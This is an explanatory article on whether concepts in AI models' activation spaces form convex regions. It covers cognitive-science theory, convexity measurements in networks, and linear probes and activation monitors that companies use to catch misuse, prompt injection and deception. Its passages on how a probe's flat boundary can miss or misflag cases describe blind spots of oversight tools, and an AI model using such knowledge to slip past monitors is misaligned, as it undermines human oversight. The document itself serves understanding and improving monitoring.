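# Are the concepts AI models learn convex regions, and what would that mean for monitoring?

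## What does it mean for a concept to be a region, a direction or a curve?

Neural networks, including the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, compute with lists of numbers. Two numbers can give the location of a point on a map, and several thousand can give the location of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Every intermediate result in a network can therefore be treated as a point in such a space. Researchers want to know where the points for a concept, such as dogs or requests to write malware, lie and what shape they form together.

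The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors argued that concepts in the human mind are convex regions (roughly, regions without dents or holes), and some researchers have looked for such regions in neural networks. Most researchers who study the insides of language models have instead treated concepts as directions, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. More recent work describes concepts as curved surfaces or collections of regions. The disagreement matters in practice because AI companies now run small detectors on the lists of numbers a model computes internally to catch misuse, and a detector's formula fixes the shape it can pick out. Even if a concept is convex, a flat boundary may not separate it from everything else, and even if one does, a detector trained on the concept may not work on new inputs.

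### From a token to a point

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores a table, the embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives a token's starting numbers as W[t] + p, where W[t] is the row for token t and p encodes the token's position in the text. Some architectures bring in position later. Apart from position, the word "bank" starts with the same numbers in a sentence about loans as in one about rivers.

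The layers change that. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's numbers on their own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h_next = h′ + MLP(h′).

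Each module adds its output to h without overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and the space of all possible activations at a layer is that layer's *activation space*. According to the paper, this space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, has 24 layers and 896 numbers per activation, so a ten-token sentence produces 240 points, ten in each layer's space. Image models work similarly on patches of a picture.

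### Three things called a concept

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, and they allow for concepts that humans have no word for. This definition leaves open what in the activation space corresponds to a concept, and people use "concept" for at least three different things.

A *concept region* is a set of activations together with a rule for membership, and the rule can be a human label or the model's classification. The dog region, for example, could be the activations for photographs that people label as dogs, or the activations that the model itself classifies as dogs. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these as data labels and model labels. The researchers took an image model that had learned from unlabelled pictures, trained a single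 classifying layer on top of it, and tested it on 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier agreed with the human label on about 47% of them. After further training of the whole model on labelled pictures, agreement rose to about 84%. A claim about the shape of "the dog region" in the first model could therefore concern two quite different sets of points, so one has to know which rule defines the region.

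A language model has no short list of classes, but we can still test which activations produce similar outputs. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token and recorded that token's activation after the first layer, A for one prompt and B for the other. They then substituted fifty evenly spaced points on the straight line from A to B, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the final activation moved. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. Between prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. They infer that the space divides into stable regions, where the output is nearly constant, with sharp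 boundaries between them. The evidence for the size of these regions is indirect, and the pattern appeared in several model families but not in Google's Gemma models.

"Concept" can also mean a direction, which is a list of numbers that changes the model's behaviour when someone adds it to an activation. Researchers call this *steering*. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the one that best induces it, using three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. For truthfulness and for sentiment, they computed the average activation of each class, such as true answers and false ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get the mean difference. A good detecting direction differs from the mean difference because it gives less weight to dimensions along which examples of the same class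 vary widely. They measured detection and steering for a continuous range of directions between the two, holding fixed the disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than those that detected best.

Concepts that can be told apart in a model's activations cannot always be steered separately. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, found that activations for mere compliance and for factual agreement lay in distinct subspaces, but adding a vector computed from both together could not shift one without the other. This failure may be specific to interventions on the residual stream, and finer-grained ones might do better. Even a direction that does steer a concept may not capture all of it. Barez and colleagues warn that a model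 with one direction that controls refusals might also represent refusal in other ways, perhaps as a curved structure.

### Convex sets, flat boundaries and curves

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. In symbols, if x and y are in the set, then tx + (1 − t)y must also be in the set for every t from 0 to 1. A solid cube is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment between its tips passes outside it.

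A *hyperplane* is a flat boundary that divides a space in two. In a plane it is a line, in ordinary space it is a plane, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions it has 4,095 dimensions. Its equation is w·x = c, where w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries of w and x. The points on one side of a hyperplane form a *half-space*. Half-spaces are convex because w·x changes at a constant rate along a segment, so if it is above c at both ends, it is above c everywhere between them. A *polytope* is a convex region with finitely many flat faces, formed by the overlap of several half-spaces.

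Two sets are *linearly separable* if they lie on opposite sides of some hyperplane. Four sets in the plane show how this differs from convexity.

| Set | Convex? | Can a straight line separate it from the rest of the plane? |
|---|---|---|
| Half-plane | Yes | Yes: its own edge |
| Disc | Yes | No |
| Ring | No: a segment across the hole leaves it | No |
| Two separate discs | No: a segment from one to the other crosses the gap | No |

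A disc is convex, but no straight line separates it from everything outside it. A straight path through its middle goes from outside to inside to outside again, and a straight boundary cannot mark both changes because it can cross that path only once. The same argument works in any number of dimensions, so no hyperplane separates a ball, or any other bounded region, from everything around it. A hyperplane can do this only when the region is a half-space.

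Whether a hyperplane can separate a region from "everything around it" depends, though, on what the surroundings contain. Two discs that do not touch are linearly separable, and a theorem of Hermann Minkowski guarantees a hyperplane between any two convex sets that do not overlap. Separability from a particular collection of points does not require convexity, since a crescent, which is not convex, can sit wholly to the left of a line with all the other data to the right. A hyperplane separates two finite samples exactly when their convex hulls, the smallest convex sets that contain them, do not overlap.

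In a high-dimensional space, it is easy to separate two sets of points with a hyperplane. If N points in K dimensions have no special alignments among them and each is labelled by a coin toss, then for large K a hyperplane will almost certainly separate the two labels as long as N is less than about 2K. In 4,096 dimensions, that limit is about 8,000 points, even though the labels are random and reflect no concept. Perfect separation of a few thousand training examples is therefore very weak evidence about a concept's shape. Accuracy on examples held back from training is much stronger evidence.

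A *manifold* is a curve or curved surface, possibly of many dimensions, that looks flat at close range, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. Suppose the activations for a concept all lie on an arc of a circle. The straight segment between any two of them leaves the circle, so the arc is not convex in the ordinary sense. But a short arc is convex if we replace the straight segment with the shortest path along the circle, because the arc contains that path. Anyone who reports that a concept is convex therefore has to specify which kind of path they used.

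### Combining concepts and passing them through layers

Joining two convex concepts, A and B, with "and" gives another convex concept. If two points are in both A and B, the segment between them is also in both, because each is convex. Joining them with "or" may not give a convex concept, as the two separate discs show. This matters for monitoring because a policy on harmful use is usually a list joined by "or". For example, a detector for cyber misuse may have to catch both malicious requests and harmful actions by the model. Even if each of these occupied a convex region, the two together might not.

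Negation is even more restrictive. A set and its complement (everything outside it) can both be convex only if the boundary between them is flat. By Minkowski's theorem, a hyperplane separates them, and since together they fill the space, their boundary must be that hyperplane. So if "harmful" is a convex region with a curved edge, "harmless" cannot be convex. If every concept is convex, then either negations don't count as concepts or every boundary is flat.

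Affine maps, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant, preserve convexity because they send straight segments to straight segments. They can rotate, shift and stretch a convex shape, for example turning a disc into an ellipse, but they can't dent it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate a transformer's residual stream, adjusting the matrices around it to match, without changing the model's behavior. A property that depended on the choice of axes would therefore tell us little about the model, and convexity is a sensible property to ask about because it doesn't depend on that choice.

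Nonlinear layers may not preserve convexity. ReLU, a common nonlinear step, replaces every negative number with zero. On the straight segment between (−2, 2) and (2, −2), it moves the ends to (0, 2) and (2, 0) but leaves the midpoint at (0, 0), so the segment becomes an L with its corner at (0, 0). If a later layer assigns to a class every point whose two coordinates add up to more than 1, both ends of the L are in the class but the corner is not. The class is therefore a half-space after the ReLU but a non-convex region before it.

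At its last layer, a classifier gives each class a linear score and picks the highest, so the region for "dog" is the set of points where the dog score is higher than every other class's score. Each comparison defines a half-space, and with 1,000 classes the region is the overlap of 999 of them. Tětková and colleagues use this kind of argument to prove that last-layer regions defined by the model's own labels are always convex. Convexity there is therefore not evidence of what the model has learned. As they note, a region in an earlier layer can be dented or split into separate pieces, and so can a region defined by human labels at any layer.

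### Probes and monitors

A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains to detect a property from activations. The simplest is the linear probe, which computes a score

s = w·h + b

from an activation h and reports the property when s exceeds a threshold. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. With w = (2, −1), b = −3 and a threshold of 0, the activation (4, 1) scores 4 and counts as a positive, while (1, 2) scores −3 and does not. Many probes pass s through a function that squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Since that function always increases with s, a cut-off on the probability is still a cut-off on s. Here a direction turns into a region: w alone is a direction, and adding a threshold gives a half-space. Raising the threshold slides the flat boundary along w without turning it.

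An *activation monitor* is a probe or similar detector that runs while the model is in use. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) lists detecting misuse, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model processes) and deceptive behaviour among its purposes. The alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that checks the conversation, but this takes more computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the monitored model has already computed its activations while answering, so only the probe adds computation. Their basic linear probe averages w·h over all the tokens of a prompt, and the system can intervene if the average is above the threshold.

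In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) score every token as it arrives and raise an alert at the first one above the threshold. Their formula has the same form, w·u + b, but u is the output of a small network that takes in earlier activations as well as the current one, so a boundary that is flat for u can be curved for h. They set the threshold to keep the *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases flagged, at or below 5% on validation conversations. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises the false alarm rate.

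When a concept fills a disc, a linear probe can score perfectly in testing and still fail in use. Suppose the activations for some kind of harmful request fill a disc, and every harmless example in the training set lies to the left of it. A probe that draws a vertical line between the two and flags everything to the right makes no errors on the training data or on held-back data from the same source. But if users send a new kind of harmless request whose activations lie to the right of the disc, the probe flags all of those too.

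## Why did cognitive scientists say that concepts are convex?

Psychologists first described concepts as regions of a space to explain how people and animals generalize from one experience to another. Gärdenfors later claimed that these regions are convex. His main argument is a short geometric one that holds for only some ways of measuring distance.

### Generalisation and prototypes

A bird that falls ill after eating an orange butterfly has to decide which other butterflies to avoid, though none is exactly like the first. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law that the tendency to treat a new stimulus like an old one falls off roughly exponentially with the psychological, rather than physical, distance between them. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, get this distance from multidimensional scaling. The method usually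 starts with people's ratings of how dissimilar pairs of stimuli are, then places each stimulus as a point so that the distances between points match the ratings as closely as possible.

Shepard derived the law from an assumption about regions. The bird takes the butterfly to belong to a class of things that make it ill. That class fills a "consequential region" of the bird's psychological space, and the bird does not know the region's location, size or shape. With a single dimension the derivation is short. Suppose the region is an interval of length s that contains the first stimulus, and that all such positions are equally likely. The chance that it also contains a second stimulus at distance d is 1 − d/s if d is less than s, and zero otherwise. Since the bird doesn't know s, we average over it. If s has the probability density s·e^(−s), the average is

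∫ (1 − d/s) · s·e^(−s) ds = e^(−d), with the integral running from d to infinity,

which is exactly exponential. The derivation assumes an interval, and on a line the intervals are exactly the convex sets. Shepard had an evolutionary reason to expect regular regions. An object that matters for survival "is never sui generis", he wrote in a passage that *Concept Formation* quotes, because it always belongs to some natural kind, and he thought evolution would have favoured regions without odd boundaries.

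In prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, a category is centred on a *prototype*, its most typical instance. The prototype shares many attributes with other members of its category and few with members of other categories. People judge robins to be more typical birds than eagles, and eagles more typical than chickens. If "bird" were defined by a checklist of necessary features, all three would qualify equally. In a similarity space, we can measure how typical something is by how close it lies to the prototype.

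### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

Gärdenfors developed these ideas into a theory in a 1990 paper and in books published in 2000 and 2014. Bechberger and Kühnberger summarise it in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). The axes of a *conceptual space* are quality dimensions, such as hue, pitch or temperature. Dimensions that a person cannot perceive separately form a domain. For example, hue, saturation and lightness form the colour domain, since nothing can have a hue without also having some lightness. Pitch and loudness form the sound domain.

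A natural property, such as red, round or sweet, is a convex region of a single domain. Simple adjectives usually express natural properties. Nouns such as "apple" express full concepts, which consist of a region in each of several domains, a weight for how much each domain matters to the concept, and information about how the domains correlate (redder apples may tend to be sweeter). The theory uses straight-line distance within a domain. Across domains, it multiplies each distance by the domain's weight and adds the results, so the difference between two apples is their weighted difference in colour plus their weighted difference in taste, and so on for the other domains.

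The 1990 paper was about induction, and it used convexity partly to exclude concepts that nobody should generalise from. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had invented the predicate "grue", which applies to green things before some future date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but it would be unreasonable to predict that emeralds will stay grue, because they would have to be blue after the date. On a chart of hue against time, grue covers two rectangles that touch at one corner. A straight line from a green point long before the date to a blue point just after the date crosses into blue before the date. Blue things before the date are not grue, so the region is not convex.

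But convexity cannot exclude grue on its own. One could redraw the chart with a different axis, on which grue is a straight strip and green splits in two. Gärdenfors replied that only spaces with natural quality dimensions count. I think the theory needs this restriction, but it means that whether grue is excluded depends largely on the choice of space.

 

Typicality comes in degrees, and so can membership. Tull, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts*, write C(x) for the degree, from 0 to 1, to which x is an instance of a concept, and require that

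C(tx + (1 − t)y) ≥ C(x)^t · C(y)^(1 − t)

for all points x and y and every t from 0 to 1. Between two fairly good examples, in other words, there can be no bad one. If we pick any cut-off and keep the points above it, the result is a convex set. A bell curve meets the requirement, as does Shepard's e^(−d) when d is the distance to a prototype. A curve with two separate humps does not.

### Why the nearest prototype gives convex regions

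Suppose people classify an object by finding the nearest prototype. An object x then goes with prototype a, and not with prototype b, if its squared distance to a is smaller:

x·x − 2a·x + a·a ≤ x·x − 2b·x + b·b.

The term x·x appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

2(b − a)·x ≤ b·b − a·a.

This is the formula for a half-space whose boundary is the hyperplane that bisects the segment from a to b at a right angle. With m prototypes, the region for a is the overlap of m − 1 half-spaces, so it is convex. For example, if the prototypes are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the region for (0, 0) contains every point whose coordinates are both at most 2. Mathematicians call such a division of a space a Voronoi tessellation.

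The prototype a nearest to a point x is the one with the highest linear score a·x − (a·a)/2, so this is a special case of the argument that a classifier's last-layer regions are convex.

The argument assumes that a person assigns each item to the nearest prototype. A person might instead accept everything within a fixed distance of one prototype, ignoring the others. The concept would then be a ball, which is also convex but has no flat faces.

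### How the argument depends on distance

The x·x terms cancel only if distance is Euclidean (straight-line). Across domains, Gärdenfors's theory uses city-block distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences on each dimension. An example uses prototypes a = (0, 0) and b = (8, 4) and three points on a line.

| Point | City-block distance to a | City-block distance to b | Euclidean distance to each |
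|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) | 9 | 11 | 8.06 |
| (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Under Euclidean distance, all three points lie on the straight boundary between the two regions. Under city-block distance, the boundary bends. The two outer points belong to a, but the point halfway between them belongs to b, so the region for a is not convex.

The philosopher José Hernández-Conde centred his criticism on this problem in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*. City-block and Euclidean distance are both calculated by raising the differences along each dimension to a power p, adding them and taking the p-th root, with p = 1 for city-block and p = 2 for Euclidean. He drew the regions for four prototypes with p set to 1, 1.7, 2 and 3, and only p = 2 made them all convex. He chose 1.7 because a 1972 experiment had found that it best fit people's judgements for dimensions they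 perceive together. Psychologists had taken such results as support for Euclidean distance, since 1.7 is closer to 2 than to 1. But a distance that is only close to Euclidean can produce regions that aren't exactly convex, though the dents may be small.

Unequal weights can make a concept's region non-convex even when the distance is Euclidean. Hernández-Conde imagines someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but few foxes, and is therefore slower to call a new animal a fox. He suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen. If the dog prototype is at (0, 0) with a weight of about 1, and the fox prototype is at (3, 0) with a weight of 2, from a single example, then an animal at (1, 0) counts as a dog, since its weighted distances to the dog and fox prototypes are 1 and 4. An animal at (4, 0) counts as a fox, with distances of 4 and 2, and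 one at (7, 0) counts as a dog again, with distances of 7 and 8. The fox region is a disc of radius 2 around (4, 0). The dog region is the rest of the plane, which isn't convex because a line between two dogs can pass through the disc.

Other kinds of bias leave the regions convex. If the person subtracts a fixed bonus from the squared distance to "dog", x·x still cancels, so the boundary moves but stays straight.

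For any p of 1 or more and equal weights, prototypes guarantee a weaker property than convexity. Each region is *star-shaped*, meaning that it has a centre from which a straight path to every other point of the region stays inside. If x is nearest to prototype a and we walk straight from x towards a, each step brings us closer to a by its full length. No step can bring us closer to another prototype by more than that, so a remains the nearest. Hernández-Conde concluded that a prototype theorist should expect star-shaped regions and nothing stronger. With unequal weights, a region can fail to be even star-shaped. For example, the straight path from the dog at (7, 0) to the dog prototype passes through the fox region.

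In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, his reply to Hernández-Conde, Gärdenfors agreed that prototypes alone imply only star-shaped regions and that other distance measures can produce non-convex ones. He denied ever claiming that all concepts come from nearest prototypes. For example, "long" and "heavy" have no prototype, but each covers everything beyond some point on a scale, which is a convex region. He knew of no psychological data that supported weighting by number of examples. He considered convexity an empirical hypothesis that goes beyond prototype theory, and argued that a list of ways it could be false shows that it has content.

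### Learning, memory and communication

Concepts may be convex for practical reasons, even if geometry doesn't force them to be. Gärdenfors appealed to cognitive economy. Someone who classifies by prototypes needs to remember only one point per concept, can classify a new object by comparing it only with those points, and can learn a concept from a handful of examples. Hernández-Conde answered that all these savings come from the prototypes and would be just as large under city-block distance, where the regions can be non-convex.

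Some direct evidence on learning comes from an experiment by Szymanik and Shane Steinert-Threlkeld, described in *Ease of learning explains semantic universals*, in which simple neural networks learned artificial systems of colour names. They argue that languages favour convex colour terms because such terms are easier to learn. But convexity alone doesn't help a learner much. For any set of points on a circle, a polygon with some of them as its corners contains none of the others. Every way of labelling the points therefore fits some convex concept, and a learner who knows every label but one can't be certain of the last. Learning gets easier when the region is also simple, with few faces or a round shape.

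Other arguments start from communication. Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, used evolutionary game theory to argue that convexity need not be a basic assumption. In games of this kind, a speaker sees a point in the space and sends one of a few words, the hearer guesses a point, and both do better the closer the guess is. Once hearers have settled on one point for each word, a speaker does best to choose the word whose point is nearest. These points then act as prototypes, and each of the speaker's categories is the region closest to one of them. Hernández-Conde objected that Jäger had assumed Euclidean distance, which guarantees that these regions are convex. The model explains why speakers would come to sort things by nearest prototype, but it gives no reason to think that the distance is Euclidean.

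In 2013 Massimo Warglien and Gärdenfors argued that convexity helps people reach a shared meaning. When two people talk, each adjusts what they mean in response to the other, and a full round of adjustment can be treated as a function that maps each point in the space to a point in the same space. If the function is continuous and the space is convex, closed and bounded, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one point doesn't move, and both people can settle on that meaning. But the theorem also holds for a crescent, which isn't convex, because a crescent can be continuously deformed into a disc. It fails for a ring, because a rotation can move every point. So the argument gives a reason for the space to have no holes, but not for it to be convex, and it doesn't show that a conversation would ever reach the fixed point.

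### Colour words in 110 languages

The best evidence from people concerns colour. *World Color Survey*, by Kay and Cook, describes a survey in which researchers interviewed an average of 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. Each speaker named the colours of 330 chips, shown one at a time in random order. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white to black. Each chip has a known position in L\*a\*b\* space, whose three axes run from black to white, green to red and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space approximates how different they look.

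In *Natural color categories are convex sets* (2009), Jäger used these data to test Gärdenfors's hypothesis. His slides for *The semantics of color terms* (2010) describe the method. Individual answers were extremely noisy, so he kept the 15 patterns that explained most of the variation in how people used words (91.6% of the variance) and discarded the rest as noise. He assigned each chip to the word that fitted it best in the cleaned data, then trained a linear classifier in L\*a\*b\* space for every pair of words. In a language with m colour words, each word's region is the overlap of m − 1 half-spaces, so it must be convex. On average, these regions classified 93.7% of the chips correctly.

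This is a much harder test than separating a few thousand points in a language model's activation space. In three dimensions, a flat boundary can be expected to separate randomly labelled points only if there are no more than about half a dozen of them, and a typical pair of colour words covers dozens of chips. The smoothing did not build in the result, since it used only the naming answers and not the positions of the chips. But it may have removed some real irregularities along with the noise, and about 6% of the chips still did not fit. So Jäger, in *Colors, features and power laws*, claims convexity only as a good approximation.

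It is more doubtful whether convexity explains anything about colour words. In *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) scored each category by dividing its size by the size of its convex hull, so a perfectly convex category scores 1. Real naming systems scored high, but so did hypothetical systems that the researchers made by shifting each real one around the circle of hues in 39 steps. Only 13% of the real systems were more convex than all of their shifted versions.

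Efficiency picked out the real systems far better than convexity did. Imel and Zaslavsky call a naming system efficient if listeners learn as much as possible about the colour for the amount of information the words carry. They found that 93% of the real systems were more efficient than all of their shifted versions. The most efficient colour systems were also mostly convex, so colour words could be convex simply because they are efficient. They also generated 971,525 perfectly convex systems, many of which were very inefficient.

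This is consistent with Gärdenfors, who claimed that natural concepts are convex, not that every convex region is a natural concept. But it leaves less for convexity to explain. Their proofs weaken the case further by showing that an optimally efficient system need not be convex. For example, two people might need a word for "straight", meaning forwards or backwards, and another for "turn", meaning left or right. Each word covers two opposite arcs on the circle of directions, so neither is convex, yet the pair can be the best possible for what they want to say.

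There is less evidence for convexity outside colour. Igor Douven found in 2016 that the containers people called typical of a category formed mostly convex regions. Bechberger and Kühnberger report a study of shape in which 62 people rated the visual similarity of 60 line drawings from 12 categories. Multidimensional scaling put the categories whose members look alike, such as birds and appliances, into small convex regions that did not overlap. The convexity is weak evidence, because the categories averaged five drawings each, and in a space of about four dimensions even five drawings chosen at random would usually enclose none of the other 55. The lack of overlap is less likely to arise by chance, though the researchers had picked these categories because their members look alike.

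### Apples, swans and children

Hernández-Conde doubted that what holds for colour, shape and sound, each a single perceptual domain, would hold for "apple", and objected that an apple's shape is not convex because it has a dent at the top. Gärdenfors called this a misunderstanding. His claim was about the space of possible shapes, in which a whole apple is one point and any shape between two apple shapes is also an apple shape. He admitted that no one can test this directly until someone specifies the dimensions of the shape domain.

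Colour raises a similar problem, because swans are black or white but not grey. Gärdenfors replied that colour isn't part of what makes something a swan. A yellow bird that was like a swan in every other way would count as one, just as black swans did when European explorers first saw them in Australia. The reply works for swans, but convexity is harder to refute if theorists can drop any domain in which a concept looks non-convex. To keep the prediction testable, they would have to decide which domains matter before looking at the region's shape.

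Correlations between domains cause another problem, which *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018) addresses. Take the concept "child", with age and height as its domains. Gärdenfors's theory uses city-block distance across domains, and it's natural to say that a point lies between two others if it is on a shortest path between them. As on a grid of streets, there can be many shortest paths between two points, and together they fill the rectangle that has those points at opposite corners. A two-year-old who is 85 cm tall and a twelve-year-old who is 150 cm tall are both ordinary children, so if "child" is convex in this sense, it also has to include a two-year-old who is 150 cm tall.

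Bechberger and Kühnberger therefore replace convex regions with star-shaped ones, and let membership fade gradually at the edges. A star-shaped region can consist of several boxes that share a central part and are arranged in steps from young and short to old and tall. The problem doesn't arise if "between" means on the straight line segment joining two points, because a slanted ellipse is then convex and captures the correlation between age and height well. So a claim that a concept spanning several domains is convex needs to define "between".

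Corina Strößner takes the worry about apples further in *Criteria for naturalness in conceptual spaces*. She points out that most arguments for convexity are about concepts in one domain, such as colours and smells, and that these are not the main examples of natural concepts. In a related talk, she adds that Jäger's evolutionary argument does not easily extend to nouns. She proposes separate criteria for concepts with several domains, based on a concept's features and how they relate to one another. "Bird" is a useful concept largely because feathers, beaks and eggs tend to occur together, and the convexity of each separate region doesn't capture that. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, question whether convexity and cognitive economy are signs of naturalness, or only of a mind that gets by with few concepts.

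Thomas Mormann's alternative, in *Prototypes, Poles, and Tessellations*, builds concepts around prototypes using topology, the part of geometry that deals with nearness and boundaries but not with distance or straightness. His concepts are, roughly, open regions with no cracks or pinholes. Joining two of them with "or", or negating one, gives another concept of the same kind, which is not generally true of convex regions. But the theory excludes much less, since two regions far apart can together count as a concept.

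### Disjunctive and socially defined concepts

Some everyday words look disjunctive. Imel and Zaslavsky give the example of Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, in which grandparents and grandchildren use the same terms for each other. On a family tree, such a term covers people two generations up and two generations down, but not the parents and children between them. Some languages also have one word for fish and another for all other animals, although land mammals and sea mammals may lie on opposite sides of fish in a space that arranges animals by similarity.

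One could defend convexity by changing the dimensions. If the axis is the number of generations between two people, regardless of direction, the Northern Paiute terms fall at a single point, 2. But changing the dimensions can also make grue convex. Allowing the change for grandparents but not for grue requires independent evidence about the space, such as ratings showing that speakers find grandparents and grandchildren similar.

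For other concepts, people decide what counts as a member. Contraband is whatever the law forbids people to import, and a customs list might include ivory, fireworks and certain cheeses. The items don't have to be similar to be listed, and a new law can add or remove any of them. Gärdenfors claims only that natural concepts are convex, so his theory makes no prediction about contraband. The same is true of many categories that an AI company's usage policy prohibits, at least where the policy is a list of dissimilar things.

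Gärdenfors's claim is also about spaces that researchers build from human judgements of similarity. A network's activation space comes from training, and the distances in it need not match what people find similar. An affine map between the two spaces would preserve convexity, but a nonlinear one might not. Researchers who score networks for convexity, or who cite Gärdenfors in support of the Minkowski hypothesis (that activations are sums of points from several convex regions), are therefore extending his theory to a space for which he offered no evidence.

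## How is convexity measured in neural networks, and what has been found?

No one can directly check whether a class forms a convex region inside a network, because the region contains infinitely many points and a dataset contains only a sample of them. Tětková and colleagues therefore devised two scores that estimate convexity from samples, which they described in a 2023 preprint and published in *Nature Communications* in July 2025. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and they can give completely different results for the same class.

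### Two scores

Both scores use the model's own labels rather than human labels. For each item in a dataset, the researchers recorded the activation at every layer and the class the model predicted. If a model had no classification layer, they added one.

The Euclidean score closely follows the definition of a convex set. To compute it, researchers take two activations at the same layer whose inputs the model put in the same class, and mark ten evenly spaced points on the straight segment between them. They feed each point into the rest of the network as if an input had produced it. The pair's score is the share of the ten points that the network puts in that class, and the class's score is the average over many pairs.

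The graph score uses only points that real inputs have produced. It links every activation to its ten nearest neighbours, then finds the shortest route along these links between two members of a class. The pair's score is the share of intermediate points on that route that belong to the class. A pair with a direct link scores 1, and a pair with no route scores 0. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a route through neighbouring points roughly follows the surface.

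Two small examples show how the scores can differ. Suppose each activation in a layer has only two numbers, the model sorts activations into cats and dogs, and we link each point to its two nearest neighbours instead of ten.

In the first example, 24 cats sit 15 degrees apart on a circle of radius 11, with a tight clump of dogs at the centre. The model classifies anything within 6 units of the centre as a dog and anything else as a cat. Between the cats at (−11, 0) and (11, 0), the ten test points lie at −9, −7, −5, ..., 9 on the horizontal axis. The model classifies the six from −5 to 5 as dogs, so the Euclidean score for this pair is 0.4. But each cat's nearest neighbours are the cats on either side of it, so the shortest path through the graph follows the circle and passes only through cats, which gives a graph score of 1.

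In the other example, the model classifies any point above a height of 0.5 as a cat. There are cats at (0, 1) and (8, 1) and dogs at (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0). Every point on the straight line between the cats has a height of 1, so the Euclidean score is 1. But each cat's two nearest neighbours are dogs, and the shortest route from one cat to the other goes through the dog at (4, 0), so the graph score is 0.

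| Arrangement | Euclidean score | Graph score | Can a straight line separate cats from dogs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cats around a clump of dogs | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| Two cats above a row of dogs | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Using the graph score to predict whether a linear probe could find the cats would give the wrong answer in both cases. A high graph score means that the examples of a class are well connected to each other in the data, but the region they form could still have a hole in the middle.

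### Results from five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues applied both scores to five models, each trained on a different kind of data. They scored each model after its original training on unlabelled data and again after *fine-tuning*, which here means further training on labelled examples. To find the chance level for the graph score, they assigned the labels at random and measured the score again. It was about 1 divided by the number of classes, because with random labels a point on a route belongs to the right class only by chance.

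| Data | Model | Classes | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.1% | 47%, 84% |
| Movement, from wrist sensors | ResNet | 4 | 25% | 72%, 77% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% | 64%, 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% | 60%, 69% |
| Blood cells under a microscope | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% | 85%, 94% |

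All the graph scores were well above chance, and fine-tuning generally raised both scores. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after. The scores were lowest for photographs, but this doesn't show that photograph classes are less convex than blood cell classes, because the scores depend on the number of classes and the number of examples in each.

The Euclidean score has no reported chance level, so some of the results are hard to interpret. In the movement model, for example, the score was already about 80% at the first layer measured. With only four classes, a single class might take up much of the space, and many segments would then stay inside it whatever the model had learned. An untrained network with the same architecture would have been a useful comparison.

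The two scores had a correlation of 0.57 across classes in the preprint. (A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together along a perfect line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) In the text model before fine-tuning, however, they had no particular correlation. The graph score stayed roughly level through the network, while the Euclidean score rose sharply in the second half. The researchers think each topic's posts were scattered over several disconnected patches, which lowers the graph score but need not affect the Euclidean one.

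In the *Supplementary Materials* to the published article, the researchers sorted photographs from 100 classes into clusters in 24 different ways, without using the labels, and computed the graph score of each set of clusters. After an adjustment for the number of clusters, the score had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of how well the clusters matched the true classes. It also correlated strongly with measures of how tight and well separated the clusters were. So the graph score seems to be largely a measure of clustering, which is a weaker property than the one Gärdenfors had in mind.

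### Does convexity predict learning?

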